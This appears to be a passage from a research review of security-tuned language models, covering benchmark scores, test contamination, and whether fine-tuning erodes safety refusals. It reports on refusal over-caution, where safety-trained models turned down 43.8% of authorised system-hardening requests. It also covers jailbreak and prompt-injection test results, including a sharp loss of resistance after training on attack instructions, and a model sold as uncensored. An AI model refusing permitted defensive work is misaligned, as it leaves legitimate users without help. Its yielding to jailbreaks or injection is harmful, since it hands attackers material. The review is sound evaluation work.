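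Models can be much better at recognising correct answers than at writing them. On RedSage-Bench's 240 open-ended questions, the top three models were two versions of RedSage and Qwen3-8B. The others got more than 70% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 40% to 51% of their written answers were correct. Models did best on offensive skills in multiple choice, but their written answers were better on general security knowledge than on offensive skills, and worst on tools.

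The final version of RedSage, RedSage-8B-DPO, got 7 percentage points more of the open-ended questions right than Qwen3-8B. With 240 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 4.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. RedSage-8B-Ins, which had the same security training, did about as well as Qwen3-8B. RedSage-8B-DPO differs from it only in having a last round of training on general examples of answers that people prefer. The 7 points may therefore reflect better-written answers rather than more security knowledge.

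Only 80 of the 240 questions are about offensive skills. For two models that each get about half of these right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is almost 8 percentage points, so the test would detect only a very large gain.

Other research also suggests that models are weak on practical procedures. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divides security knowledge into 345 detailed points and tests 12 popular models with 11,050 questions. The best overall accuracy was 85.42%, but the models were notably weak at using professional tools and uncommon commands. Similarly, every model tested on RedSage-Bench scored lowest on Kali tools. Adapted models had plenty of room to improve there, but Foundation-Sec-8B scored slightly lower than its base and Llama-Primus-Base barely changed.

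Multiple choice may therefore hide some improvement in practical skill, but no published result shows that it does.

### Models tuned for attack

WhiteRabbitNeo and its successor DeepHat should be the most likely models to show a gain in offensive knowledge. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe DeepHat as optimised for offensive work, including red teaming and writing exploits. However, the published comparisons either don't test offensive knowledge or don't compare the models with the ones they were built from.

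Kassianik and colleagues tested WhiteRabbitNeo V2 alongside the Llama models it was built from. These are the changes in points:

| Test | 8B version | 70B version |
|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| CyberMetric-500 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| SecBench | +0.3 | +0.4 |

All eight score changes are smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Even the root cause mapping score stayed flat, although it rose in every model given continued pretraining on large amounts of security text. But these tests include too few questions about attacks to show whether WhiteRabbitNeo learned anything about them.

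DeepHat-V1-7B scored 85.07% on the offensive skills part of RedSage-Bench, 4.17 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But this version of DeepHat was built from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Suryanto and colleagues did not test, so their results don't show whether it improved on its base model. Models from the Qwen family tend to score higher than Llama 3.1 8B even without security training. Qwen3-8B, a later general model with no special training in attacks, scored 86.16%, 1.09 points more than DeepHat.

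Weerawardhena and colleagues used other tests to compare DeepHat with a closer relative of its base, the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepHat scored 9.2 points higher on root cause mapping and 5.1 points lower on SecBench. The two models were within one point of each other on the remaining four tests. The gain in root cause mapping is about the same size as Cisco's and Trend Micro's, so DeepHat may have learned the labels from its million questions and answers. Some of the difference may also come from Alibaba's extra training on code, which the general model did not have.

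DeepHat may be better at attacks than its other knowledge would suggest. It led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 4.17 points on offensive skills but only 1.20 on general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's lead over the same model was more even, at 5.26 and 4.40. Training on attacks would produce that pattern, but so might a base model that specialises in code, or a greater willingness to answer. Testing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

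*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduces a collection of deliberately attack-like, "pseudo-malicious" security instructions and compares several models before and after training on it. Average scores on the 500-question version of CyberMetric rose by 14.29%. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 92.50%, on a version with only 80 questions, where each question is worth more than a percentage point.

This shows that training on such material can raise a security exam score, but not that it adds offensive knowledge, because CyberMetric mainly tests reference knowledge. The first runs also used a basic program to pick out the models' answers, which lowered accuracy. Part of an improvement like this can come from clearer answers, since training on examples also teaches a model how to reply.

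### WMDP-Cyber: the missing comparison

Most WMDP-Cyber questions concern attacks, so it would be a useful check on RedSage-Bench. The developers report no scores on it, even in Cisco's most recent report, for which Yang and colleagues ran ten security tests. There also seems to be no independent comparison in the research literature.

Scores for other models show that the test has plenty of room for improvement. Li and colleagues got 42.9% from Zephyr-7B and 45.8% from the much larger Yi-34B. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which Easley and Farquhar used, scored 58%. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four larger open-weight models:

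| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Code World Model (32B) | 63.6 ± 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 ± 2.1 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and they are about as wide as expected for a test with 1,987 questions. An 8B Llama model would probably score between Zephyr-7B and Gemma 2 9B. If so, training on security text would have to raise its score by at least ten points to match the best of these models. Meta chose not to retrain any of the models for misuse in this assessment, so its results don't show how much such training could raise scores.

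The missing test would be easy to run, because all the models and questions are public:

1. Test each adapted model against its actual base. The clearest pairs are Foundation-Sec-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama-Primus-Base with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and RedSage-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B-Base. DeepHat-V1-7B belongs with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.
2. Use Li and colleagues' method for every model. It shows the question without solved examples and takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. This prevents refusals and badly formatted answers from affecting the score.
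3. Have security experts mark the harmless questions before seeing any results, and report the rest separately. By Easley and Farquhar's estimate, about 16% are harmless.
4. Save every answer and compare the two models question by question.
5. Run root cause mapping with the same models. If an adapted model improves there but not on WMDP-Cyber, a fault in the set-up is an unlikely explanation.

Each model would only need to output one letter per question, so the comparison would probably take less than a day on a single graphics processor.

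The smallest gain that the test could detect depends on how often the two models give different results. If *d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, the paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about

2.8 × √(*d* ÷ 1,987)

The 2.8 is the sum of the usual 1.96 standard errors and another 0.84, which raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. The results in the table are in percentage points.

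| Comparison | Smallest observed gain clear of chance | True gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, results differ on 10% of questions | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Paired, results differ on 20% of questions | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Paired, results differ on 30% of questions | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Unpaired, both models near 50% | 3.1 | 4.4 |

If results differ on a fifth of the questions, the test would reliably detect a gain as small as about 2.8 points, or 56 questions, which is roughly the difference between Zephyr-7B's and Yi-34B's scores. Leaving out the harmless questions would raise this threshold to about 3.1 points.

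WMDP-Cyber could therefore show whether security training adds a moderate or large amount of hazardous knowledge, but it has too few questions to detect a very small gain. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.9 points, the same as Foundation-Sec-8B's on RedSage-Bench, would take about 19,000 questions. If the two models' results differed on a fifth of the questions, a measured gain near zero would still make a true gain of more than two points unlikely.

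If an adapted model scored higher than its base, the result would need one more check, because the model may only have become better at using what its base already knew. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. If probes did equally well on both models while the adapted model's own answers improved, the training probably made existing knowledge easier to use. If probes also did better on the adapted model, it more likely gained new knowledge.

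## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

The gain on root cause mapping is the most reliable result in these comparisons. Llama-Primus-Base beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it by 8.7 points in Trend Micro's test, 8.1 in Cisco's and 10.2 in the RedSage team's. Most of the other changes are less reliable, and some reverse when another team runs the test. On the SecEval exam, the same two models show a gain of 0.4 points, a loss of 1.4 or a gain of 25.8, depending on which team tested them.

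### One model, three scores on the same exam

All three teams ran SecEval on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they tested it in different ways, and its score ranged from 35.4% to 85.5%.

| | Trend Micro | Cisco | RedSage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | First five questions | None | None |
| Temperature | Not stated | 0.3, ten runs | 0 |
| How the program finds the answer | Takes an immediate answer | Searches the reply for a pattern | Checks the start of the reply or searches for a pattern |
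| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.7% | 85.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-Primus-Base | 50.1% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| Change in points | +0.4 | −1.4 | +25.8 |

The teams may not have scored the same questions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes SecEval as "multiple-choice, multiple-option", meaning a question can have several correct options. Cisco's prompt calls for exactly one letter, so a model that followed it would fail any question that needed two. A score of 85.5% suggests Cisco left such questions out or gave credit for partial answers.

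The number of questions fits the first explanation. Kassianik and colleagues count about 1,200 questions, while Suryanto and colleagues used the full set of more than 2,000. Suppose a model got 85.5% of 1,200 single-answer questions right and failed 800 others. Its score on the whole exam would be

(0.855 × 1,200) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 51%

which is close to Trend Micro's 49.7%. This could be a coincidence, because Kassianik and colleagues call their 1,200 questions the English section and don't mention how many answers each one has.

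The RedSage team's much lower score probably has more to do with how its program extracts answers from replies than with the model's knowledge. The program can mark a reply wrong for opening with a pleasantry, even if it contains the right letter. In the same study, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.3% when given five solved examples, and Meta's instruction tuning is unlikely to have erased a third of that model's knowledge.

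Scores from different studies can't be compared. Comparing Trend Micro's score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Cisco's score for Llama-Primus-Base would suggest that training on security text raised the score by 34.4 points. Swapping which study each score comes from would suggest that the training lowered it by 35.4 points.

One remedy is to publish the scoring rules along with the scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of 23 tasks from eight security benchmarks (48,662 questions), states which answers count towards each task's score. It keeps empty and unreadable answers in the total, so a model can't raise its average by failing to answer hard questions.

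### Learning the subject or learning how to answer

Comparing two models within one study removes differences between laboratories, but the result can still mislead if one model is better at giving answers in the expected form. For example, other results from Suryanto and colleagues indicate that most of the 25.8-point gain on SecEval doesn't come from greater knowledge. Scores are percentages, and no model was given solved examples.

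| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-Primus-Base | Llama-Primus-Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval | 35.4 | 61.2 | 39.3 |
| SECURE, known vulnerabilities | 82.9 | 65.1 | 82.7 |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 58.2 | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 58.3 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

Llama-Primus-Merged was built from a model trained on the same security text, but blending it with Meta's model restored much of Meta's style of answering. If the SecEval gain came from added knowledge, the later tuning and blending would have had to erase 85% of it while leaving the root cause score unchanged. More likely, Llama-Primus-Base scored higher simply because its answers were in a form that the scoring program could read.

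The same problem can also make training look harmful. Llama-Primus-Base lost 17.8 points on SECURE's true-or-false questions about CVE records, even though Trend Micro had trained it on half a million vulnerability records. The loss almost disappears in the merged model, so format probably caused it too.

Few-shot prompting reduces this problem by showing both models five solved examples in the required form. With this method, the SecEval gain for these two models was only 0.4 points. But the examples themselves can affect scores. When Cisco changed them from run to run, root cause scores had standard deviations of 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 for Foundation-Sec-8B. When Weerawardhena and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions at the same temperature without examples, the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.5 points. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the choice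 of examples.

This matters for Trend Micro's results because Yu and colleagues used only one set of examples per test. If their scores vary as much as Cisco's, and the two models' scores vary independently, the standard deviation of the root cause gain is

√(2.4² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.9 points

The measured gain of 8.7 points is three times its estimated uncertainty. The same calculation gives an uncertainty of 1.4 points for CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, where the gain was 2.6, and 1.2 points for CyberMetric-500, where the gain was 1.0. Both models were tested on the same examples, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. Even so, Trend Micro's small exam gains could easily come from a lucky choice of examples.

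The root cause gain appears with and without solved examples, so learning the answer format can't explain much of it. Learning to write "CWE-" and a number doesn't help unless the number is right. A model could still improve without understanding flaws any better, by learning which labels are most common and guessing those when unsure. Testing a program that always gives the most common label would show how much such guessing could raise the score.

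Training on security questions can make measured gains even harder to interpret. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that putting a lot of security data into the later training stages made their knowledge tests less useful for comparing versions of the model. They relied on the earlier pretraining to supply the knowledge instead.

### Why Trend Micro and Cisco disagree about severity

Llama-Primus-Base predicts the severity of vulnerabilities better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Trend Micro's test, but worse in Cisco's. The companies report their results on different scales, but either scale can be converted to the other.

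| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-Primus-Merged | Llama-Primus-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, average error | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Trend Micro, converted to Cisco's score | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Cisco, score | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.754 |
| Cisco, converted to average error | 1.85 | 2.10 | 2.46 |

The conversion can't change the order of the models, so it isn't the cause of the conflict. The treatment of invalid replies matters more. CTIBench's original method leaves them out, while Cisco counts each one as an error of 10. Yu and colleagues don't mention any such penalty, and their five solved examples would have made invalid replies less common anyway.

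A fairly small number of invalid replies could reconcile the two results. If a share *m* of the replies are invalid and the average error on the rest is *e*, Cisco's method gives an average error of

(1 − *m*) × *e* + 10 × *m*

If Trend Micro's figures are the true errors on valid replies, Cisco's results imply that about 7% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies were invalid, 11% of Llama-Primus-Merged's and 15% of Llama-Primus-Base's.

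Cisco's tests of general skills support this explanation. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as to use a certain format, the three models scored 79.1%, 73.8% and 68.6%. The lowest-scoring model is also the one that would have given the most invalid replies if the explanation is correct. But Cisco has not published the number of invalid replies, and the lack of solved examples may also have made the valid ratings less accurate.

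Both results can therefore be correct. Trend Micro's result is closer to measuring what the model knows, while Cisco's is closer to measuring what someone would get by asking it directly. Because they conflict, there is little firm evidence that the security text improved the model's reasoning about attacks.

It also weakens Trend Micro's headline improvement of 15.88%, about half of which comes from severity. Putting Cisco's two severity errors into Trend Micro's formula, and leaving the other six results as they are, gives:

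- Before: 3.5650 − 1.85 = 1.7150
- After: 3.7493 − 2.46 = 1.2893

The improvement becomes a fall of 24.8%. This calculation mixes two studies, so it doesn't estimate the model's quality, but it shows that one test out of seven can reverse the overall result. With Cisco's severity scores, which can't exceed 1, the total would still rise by 2.8%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* avoids this problem by leaving raw severity errors out of its benchmark summaries and including only bounded scores where higher is better.

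### Did the models memorise the answers?

Root cause questions come from public CVE records, and so does much of the training text. An adapted model might therefore recall a memorized label instead of working it out from the vulnerability's description. That would inflate the gain on old vulnerabilities without helping the model classify new ones.

However, a CVE record doesn't always contain the answer. Kassianik and colleagues reproduce a record as an example of the text they wanted to keep. It describes a 2016 flaw in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and lists dates, affected packages and links, but no CWE label. A model that memorised the whole record would still have to infer the label. Other public pages show the description and the label together, so the training text probably also included some complete answers.

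Trend Micro's separate training runs are also evidence against simple memorisation. The collection with half a million vulnerability records raised the root cause score by 1.9 points, while the filtered web text raised it by 7.7. If the gains came mainly from recalling individual records, the first collection should have helped more, unless the web text contained more of the labels.

The clearest overlap between training data and benchmark questions is in Primus-Reasoning, the worked answers that Trend Micro used to train Llama-Primus-Reasoning. Yu and colleagues had o1-preview solve CTIBench questions and kept the correct solutions, including 728 for the 1,000 root cause questions. They disclosed this and did not evaluate the resulting model on CTIBench.

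Weerawardhena and colleagues later searched Primus-Reasoning and several general instruction collections for test questions. They looked for exact matches, shared word sequences and similar meaning, and used a language model to check the matches in meaning. The table shows the percentage of each test's questions that they found in Primus-Reasoning.

| Test | Exact match | Shared word sequences | Similar meaning | Similar meaning, checked |
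|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| CTIBench, severity prediction | 83.1 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 72.6 |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three unchecked searches found 79% to 91% of the root cause questions. They also found most of the severity questions, although Yu and colleagues kept only 231 solutions for those. The two tasks have identical exact-match figures, which suggests that they share many vulnerability descriptions, so a solution to one would also contain the text of the other.

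This kind of search can produce false matches because security texts share so much vocabulary. The search for similar meaning matched 33.2% of the questions in CyberMetric-500 to text in Alpaca, a general instruction collection. Only 2.2% remained after the language model checked the matches.

The overlap doesn't affect the root cause gains of Llama-Primus-Base or Llama-Primus-Merged, because Trend Micro built both without these worked answers. Overlap is harder to rule out for Foundation-Sec-8B. Kassianik and colleagues don't mention removing test questions from its pretraining text, and outsiders can't search that text. Its size is also unclear, since Kassianik and colleagues give 5.1 billion tokens and Yang and colleagues give 8 billion.

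The best way to separate memory from skill is to test models on vulnerabilities published after their training text was collected. Cisco's CWE-Prediction test comes close, and both Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama-Primus-Merged scored higher on it than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct's lead was 14.3 points, down from 17.3 on the older questions. If memorised answers caused the whole drop, they would account for about 17% of the original lead. The true share could be higher if Cisco's training text included some of the newer entries, or lower because the two tests differ in more than age. A cleaner test of Foundation-Sec-8B would use only vulnerabilities published after its data cutoff of 10 April 2025.

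Newer benchmarks make such tests easier to build. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes AthenaBench as a successor to CTIBench that removes duplicate CVE and CWE items and keeps drawing new questions from live sources. Ovadia and colleagues tested their security models on four AthenaBench tasks, but took the root cause mapping task from CTIBench. They also used PrimeVul, which separates older code from newer code and tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real C and C++ functions.

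### Developers choose their own tests

The companies that publish these models also choose which tests to report. They have a reason to favour tests on which their models do well, and doing so would make the average gain look larger than it is.

Cisco's first report shows how much judgement goes into choosing benchmarks. Kassianik and colleagues left out SecEval because they considered it saturated, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 86% and GPT-4 only 90%. But they kept CyberMetric-500, where the gap was about the same, with Llama at 84.8% and GPT-4o-mini at 88.9%. They also left out SecQA because they considered its roughly 120 questions too few.

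In the RedSage team's results, Foundation-Sec-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 2.6 points on the four security scores that Cisco reported, and by 0.6 points on five that Cisco left out (SecEval, MMLU computer security and three parts of SECURE). Root cause mapping explains the whole difference, because without it the average gain on Cisco's chosen tests falls to 0.2 points. Cisco's selection therefore made the average look better, but it doesn't seem to have hidden a large loss.

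Cisco has also published unfavorable results, including flat or lower exam scores in both of its first two reports. It brought SecEval back in the second report, although its model scored lower than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it. These results make it less likely that Cisco discarded every test that went badly.

The summaries are more favourable than the tables. Weerawardhena and colleagues write in their abstract that their model outperforms Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "on a range of cybersecurity tasks", but it was ahead on only two of the six security tests they report. Two of the six security tests in the main chart for Cisco's reasoning model are Cisco's own and unpublished, so outsiders can't rerun them. But the chart also leaves out the model's largest gain, which was on technique extraction.

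Choosing between versions of a model can also inflate a result. Yu and colleagues picked the best-scoring of eleven merging ratios and reported that model's results on the same tests, so some of its advantage may be luck that wouldn't carry over to new questions. They also used security tests to decide whether to remove duplicate web pages from the training text. They could have avoided the problem by using some questions for these decisions and reporting results only on the rest.

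The RedSage team provides an outside check on Cisco's and Trend Micro's models, but it also has a competing model, RedSage. That model should have an advantage on RedSage-Bench because its training text overlaps with the benchmark.

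## Do the adapted models still refuse harmful requests?

Cisco's and Trend Micro's chat models seem to refuse harmful requests at least as often as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evidence on hacking requests in particular is weak, because Cisco reports one score for all kinds of harm and Trend Micro's malware test counts any computer code as a failure. Security training has badly weakened safeguards in other models, and Kindo leaves DeepHat uncensored on purpose.

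An adapted model that refuses fewer harmful requests can give users more harmful information than the model it was built from, even if it has no more knowledge. Only the instruction-tuned versions can show a change in refusals, because pretrained models like Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec-8B were never trained to refuse. Both pretrained models are also free to download, so refusals in the chat versions don't keep the underlying knowledge from anyone who knows how to use a pretrained model.

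### Cisco's 92%

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether a model complies. Cisco has published two sets of HarmBench results, one in the model card for Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (August 2025) and one in its report on the reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused or answered safely.

| Model | Model card, 2025 | Reasoning report, 2026 |
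|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.43 | 62.75 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 91.98 | 95.00 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct with LlamaGuard | 99.25 | not tested |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | not yet released | 93.00 |

LlamaGuard is a separate model that checks requests and replies, and blocks the harmful ones. It protects a company's users well, but anyone running the weights on their own hardware can leave it out.

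The card's first two figures correspond to 289 and 367 safe replies out of 399. The lead of 78 replies is more than seven standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. But Llama's score differs by almost ten points between the two columns, although Meta's model did not change, so the set-up affects the result.

Cisco's lead is surprising because Weerawardhena and colleagues say the model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. One possible explanation is its system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation to steer the model. In it, Cisco tells the model to "politely but firmly refuse" harmful requests, especially those for malware or ransomware, and to turn down any question that isn't about cybersecurity.

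That second instruction could raise the HarmBench score a good deal. A model that declines to write a harassing message because harassment is off topic gets the same credit as one that declines because it is harmful. Yang and colleagues used the default system prompt for the 95.00% result. Weerawardhena and colleagues don't say whether they used it for their own result, but they say that users can change or replace it. The prompt may also make the model less likely to refuse security questions, because it tells the model that the user is a security professional whom it must help.

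Weerawardhena and colleagues used 400 prompts from "a broad range of risk categories" and don't say how many concern hacking, so we can't infer much from the overall score about how the model handles hacking requests. For example, if 60 of the prompts concerned hacking, the model could have responded safely to anywhere from 47% to 100% of them, depending on how many of its 32 unsafe replies were to those prompts.

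A small outside test does focus on attacks. The model card for *Llama Quantara Sentinel 8B* (2026), a further-trained version of Cisco's chat model, reports that Cisco's original refused 42 of 46 requests (91.3%) and gave away attack-related material in four cases. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%, and Sentinel's developer had a product to promote. The result suggests that Cisco's model refuses most requests of this kind, but the card gives no score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it doesn't show whether Cisco's model refuses more of them than Llama.

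### Which way do Trend Micro's figures point?

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-Primus-Merged with garak, a free toolkit that sends a model many problematic prompts and checks the replies automatically. They report "no significant differences" from Llama, but in their table the malware figure doubles and a figure for jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals) rises by almost 13 percentage points. It is unclear from the table whether a higher percentage is safer.

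The last row below comes from Trend Micro's model card and a different test, XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Llama-Primus-Merged (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware generation | 14.34 | 29.00 | +14.66 |
| "DAN" jailbreaks | 28.98 | 41.70 | +12.72 |
| Encoded jailbreaks | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxic text | 90.03 | 85.40 | −4.63 |
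| Hidden instructions | 75.55 | 74.00 | −1.55 |
| Hallucination and injection ("goodside") | 77.08 | 72.10 | −4.98 |
| Injection of web code | 100.00 | 98.30 | −1.70 |
| Repeating copyrighted text | 95.71 | 96.90 | +1.19 |
| Hallucination ("snowball") | 59.67 | 84.20 | +24.53 |
| XSTest | 93.20 | 83.20 | −10.00 |

The table's percentages are almost certainly pass rates, so higher means safer. The toolkit, garak, can report either pass rates or failure rates, and a sample in its *Reading the results* shows 17 acceptable replies out of 20 next to a failure rate of 15%. But if the table showed failure rates, its other rows would mean that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed 90% of the toxicity test and complied with every encoded jailbreak, which is very unlikely for a popular chat model.

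On that reading, Llama-Primus-Merged did better than Llama on malware and DAN jailbreaks but slightly worse on toxic text and hidden instructions. About 86% of Llama's replies to malware requests failed the test, compared with 71% of Llama-Primus-Merged's. The XSTest result also fits that reading if the percentage is the share of harmless questions that the model answered. Wrong refusals would then have risen from 6.8% to 16.8%, which suggests that the model became more inclined to refuse in general.

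These figures don't measure how often either model helps someone write malware. According to garak's reference pages, the tool looks for code in any programming language and passes a reply that has none. It therefore fails a reply with a harmless snippet but passes one that gives a detailed plan in plain English.

The detector also had a bug at the time. It mistook ordinary words beginning with "sys", such as "system", for Python code (aishwaryap, 2025, *Bug fix in python regex in malwaregen.AnyCode detector*), so a model could fail by replying that it won't help anyone damage a computer system. Yu and colleagues list garak as accessed in February 2025, and the toolkit's maintainers accepted the fix that July. The bug affected both models, but it may have caused more false failures for Llama if Llama's refusals used such words more often.

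Garak's developers warn in its *FAQ* that the results have no scientific validity and that scores from different tests aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues don't report how many prompts each test used, so readers can't tell which changes are larger than chance would explain. The fairest conclusion is that the tests found no sign that Trend Micro's training made the model more willing to produce malware.

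The way Trend Micro built its model gives some reason to expect that it still refuses harmful requests. The company started from a model that Meta had already trained to refuse, changed it slightly, and merged the result with Meta's original. But Yu and colleagues recommend the model for research only, because it has no mechanism for handling harmful content.

### A much larger loss after training on attack instructions

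*CyberLLMInstruct* reports a far worse result. Researchers at the University of Kent assembled 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers. About 35% of the pairs concern malware, about 25% concern phishing and other forms of manipulation, and the rest cover subjects such as password attacks and previously unknown flaws. Some pairs are ordinary teaching material, while others imitate malicious requests and answer them in harmless pseudocode, which is an outline of a program rather than working code.

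They attacked seven open-weight models before and after fine-tuning them on these pairs. The 275 attacks combined 25 weaknesses with 11 techniques for disguising or strengthening an attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table shows the scores for prompt injection, which fell the most.

| Model | Before | After |
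|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Every model's score fell in all ten categories of the test. Prompt injection means manipulating a model's behaviour through its input, which is different from asking it for something harmful. The category closest to refusals is misleadingly called "data and model poisoning" and covers bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and personal safety. Llama 3.1 8B's score in that category fell from 0.93 to 0.20.

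The paper's reference for Llama 3.1 8B links to the pretrained version, which has no refusal training and should not have a starting score of 0.95 on a test of resistance to attack. The team may have used the Instruct version and linked to the wrong page. If it did use the pretrained version, the test must give high scores for something other than refusing, such as replies too muddled to do harm.

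The experiment also can't show how much of the loss came from the malicious examples, because the team didn't train comparison models on harmless text. The team acknowledges that this question remains open. Related research suggests that both the examples and the fine-tuning itself contribute. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on harmless data, including school maths problems and code. Adding harmful samples weakened the models' safety further. No independent team appears to have repeated the Kent experiment.

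The Kent result doesn't carry over directly to Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct or Llama-Primus-Merged. Continued pretraining uses documents, which don't show an assistant agreeing to a user's request. The Kent data consists entirely of requests with answers, so it trains a model to comply, including with requests that sound malicious. The Kent training was also much more intensive, with five times as many passes through the data as Trend Micro's continued pretraining and a learning rate 200 times as high. Cisco and Trend Micro both followed continued pretraining with general instruction tuning, whereas the Kent team tested its models straight after training them on security instructions.

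RedSage is a closer match because its instruction tuning included about 38,900 conversations drawn from offensive security material. HarmBench results for RedSage-8B-Ins and Qwen3-8B would help show whether a milder version of the same training weakens refusals.

### When refusing is the wrong answer

A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement in a security model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how leading safety-trained models respond to authorised defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Telling the models that the user had permission made them refuse more often. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how closely a request resembles a harmful one and don't reason about its purpose.

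Weerawardhena and colleagues at Cisco make a similar complaint, that strict safeguards are one reason security teams struggle to use commercial models. A customer would therefore want Cisco's model to refuse fewer legitimate requests than its rivals do, but HarmBench can't measure that because all its prompts are harmful.

A useful test would combine requests for help with attacks and legitimate requests that sound similar. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 has both kinds. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, describes CyberSecEval 2's 500 requests to misuse a code-running tool and its "false refusal rate", the share of harmless security requests that a model declines. Neither Weerawardhena and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report results on CyberSecEval 2. For a fair comparison, the adapted model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct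 would each need to be tested twice, once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt that is the same for both.

### What the cards and licences allow

The model card for Cisco's chat model, like the one for Foundation-Sec-8B, allows red-team attack plans. Foundation AI also lists simulating attacks and predicting an intruder's next steps among the intended uses. It rules out malware, phishing messages, scripts for manipulating people and any illegal use. It advises companies to add filters, monitor high-risk applications and have qualified staff review the output.

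All of this depends on the person running the model. The model card describes the out-of-scope uses as "neither recommended nor intended", which is advice rather than a technical barrier, and refers readers to a separate notice for the licence.

Trend Micro releases Llama-Primus-Merged under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. On the model card, Yu and colleagues add that users must also comply with Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement. In the paper's ethics statement, they advise using the model only for research, but the MIT licence imposes no such limit. A company can enforce licence terms only against violators it knows about.

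Kindo takes the opposite approach to refusals with DeepHat, which Weerawardhena and colleagues call "intentionally uncensored". This is a selling point for professional testers who are tired of having their requests refused. DeepHat may also be the clearest case of a model that gives users more information than its base does without containing much more knowledge, since an earlier version scored almost the same as its Llama base, though on tests that barely covered attacks. There seems to be no published comparison of how often DeepHat and its current base refuse the same requests.

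## Does more security knowledge make a model better at carrying out attacks?

Extra security knowledge seems to help models the size of Foundation-Sec-8B very little in carrying out attacks. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write exact commands for security programs. Working from memory, the security-adapted 8B models scored at most 3.8 points higher than comparable general models. Nobody appears to have tested Foundation-Sec-8B, Llama-Primus or RedSage against its base model on a capture-the-flag challenge or a simulated network. Other small models have improved far more from practising attacks than these models did from training on security text.

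### From answering to acting

A harness is a program that connects a language model to a computer. It runs each command the model writes and sends the output back to the model as input for its next response.

Carrying out an attack takes several skills that a multiple-choice question doesn't test. The model has to plan a sequence of steps, write commands with correct syntax, find the useful line in a page of output, and try something else when a command fails.

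Errors also compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*p*ⁿ

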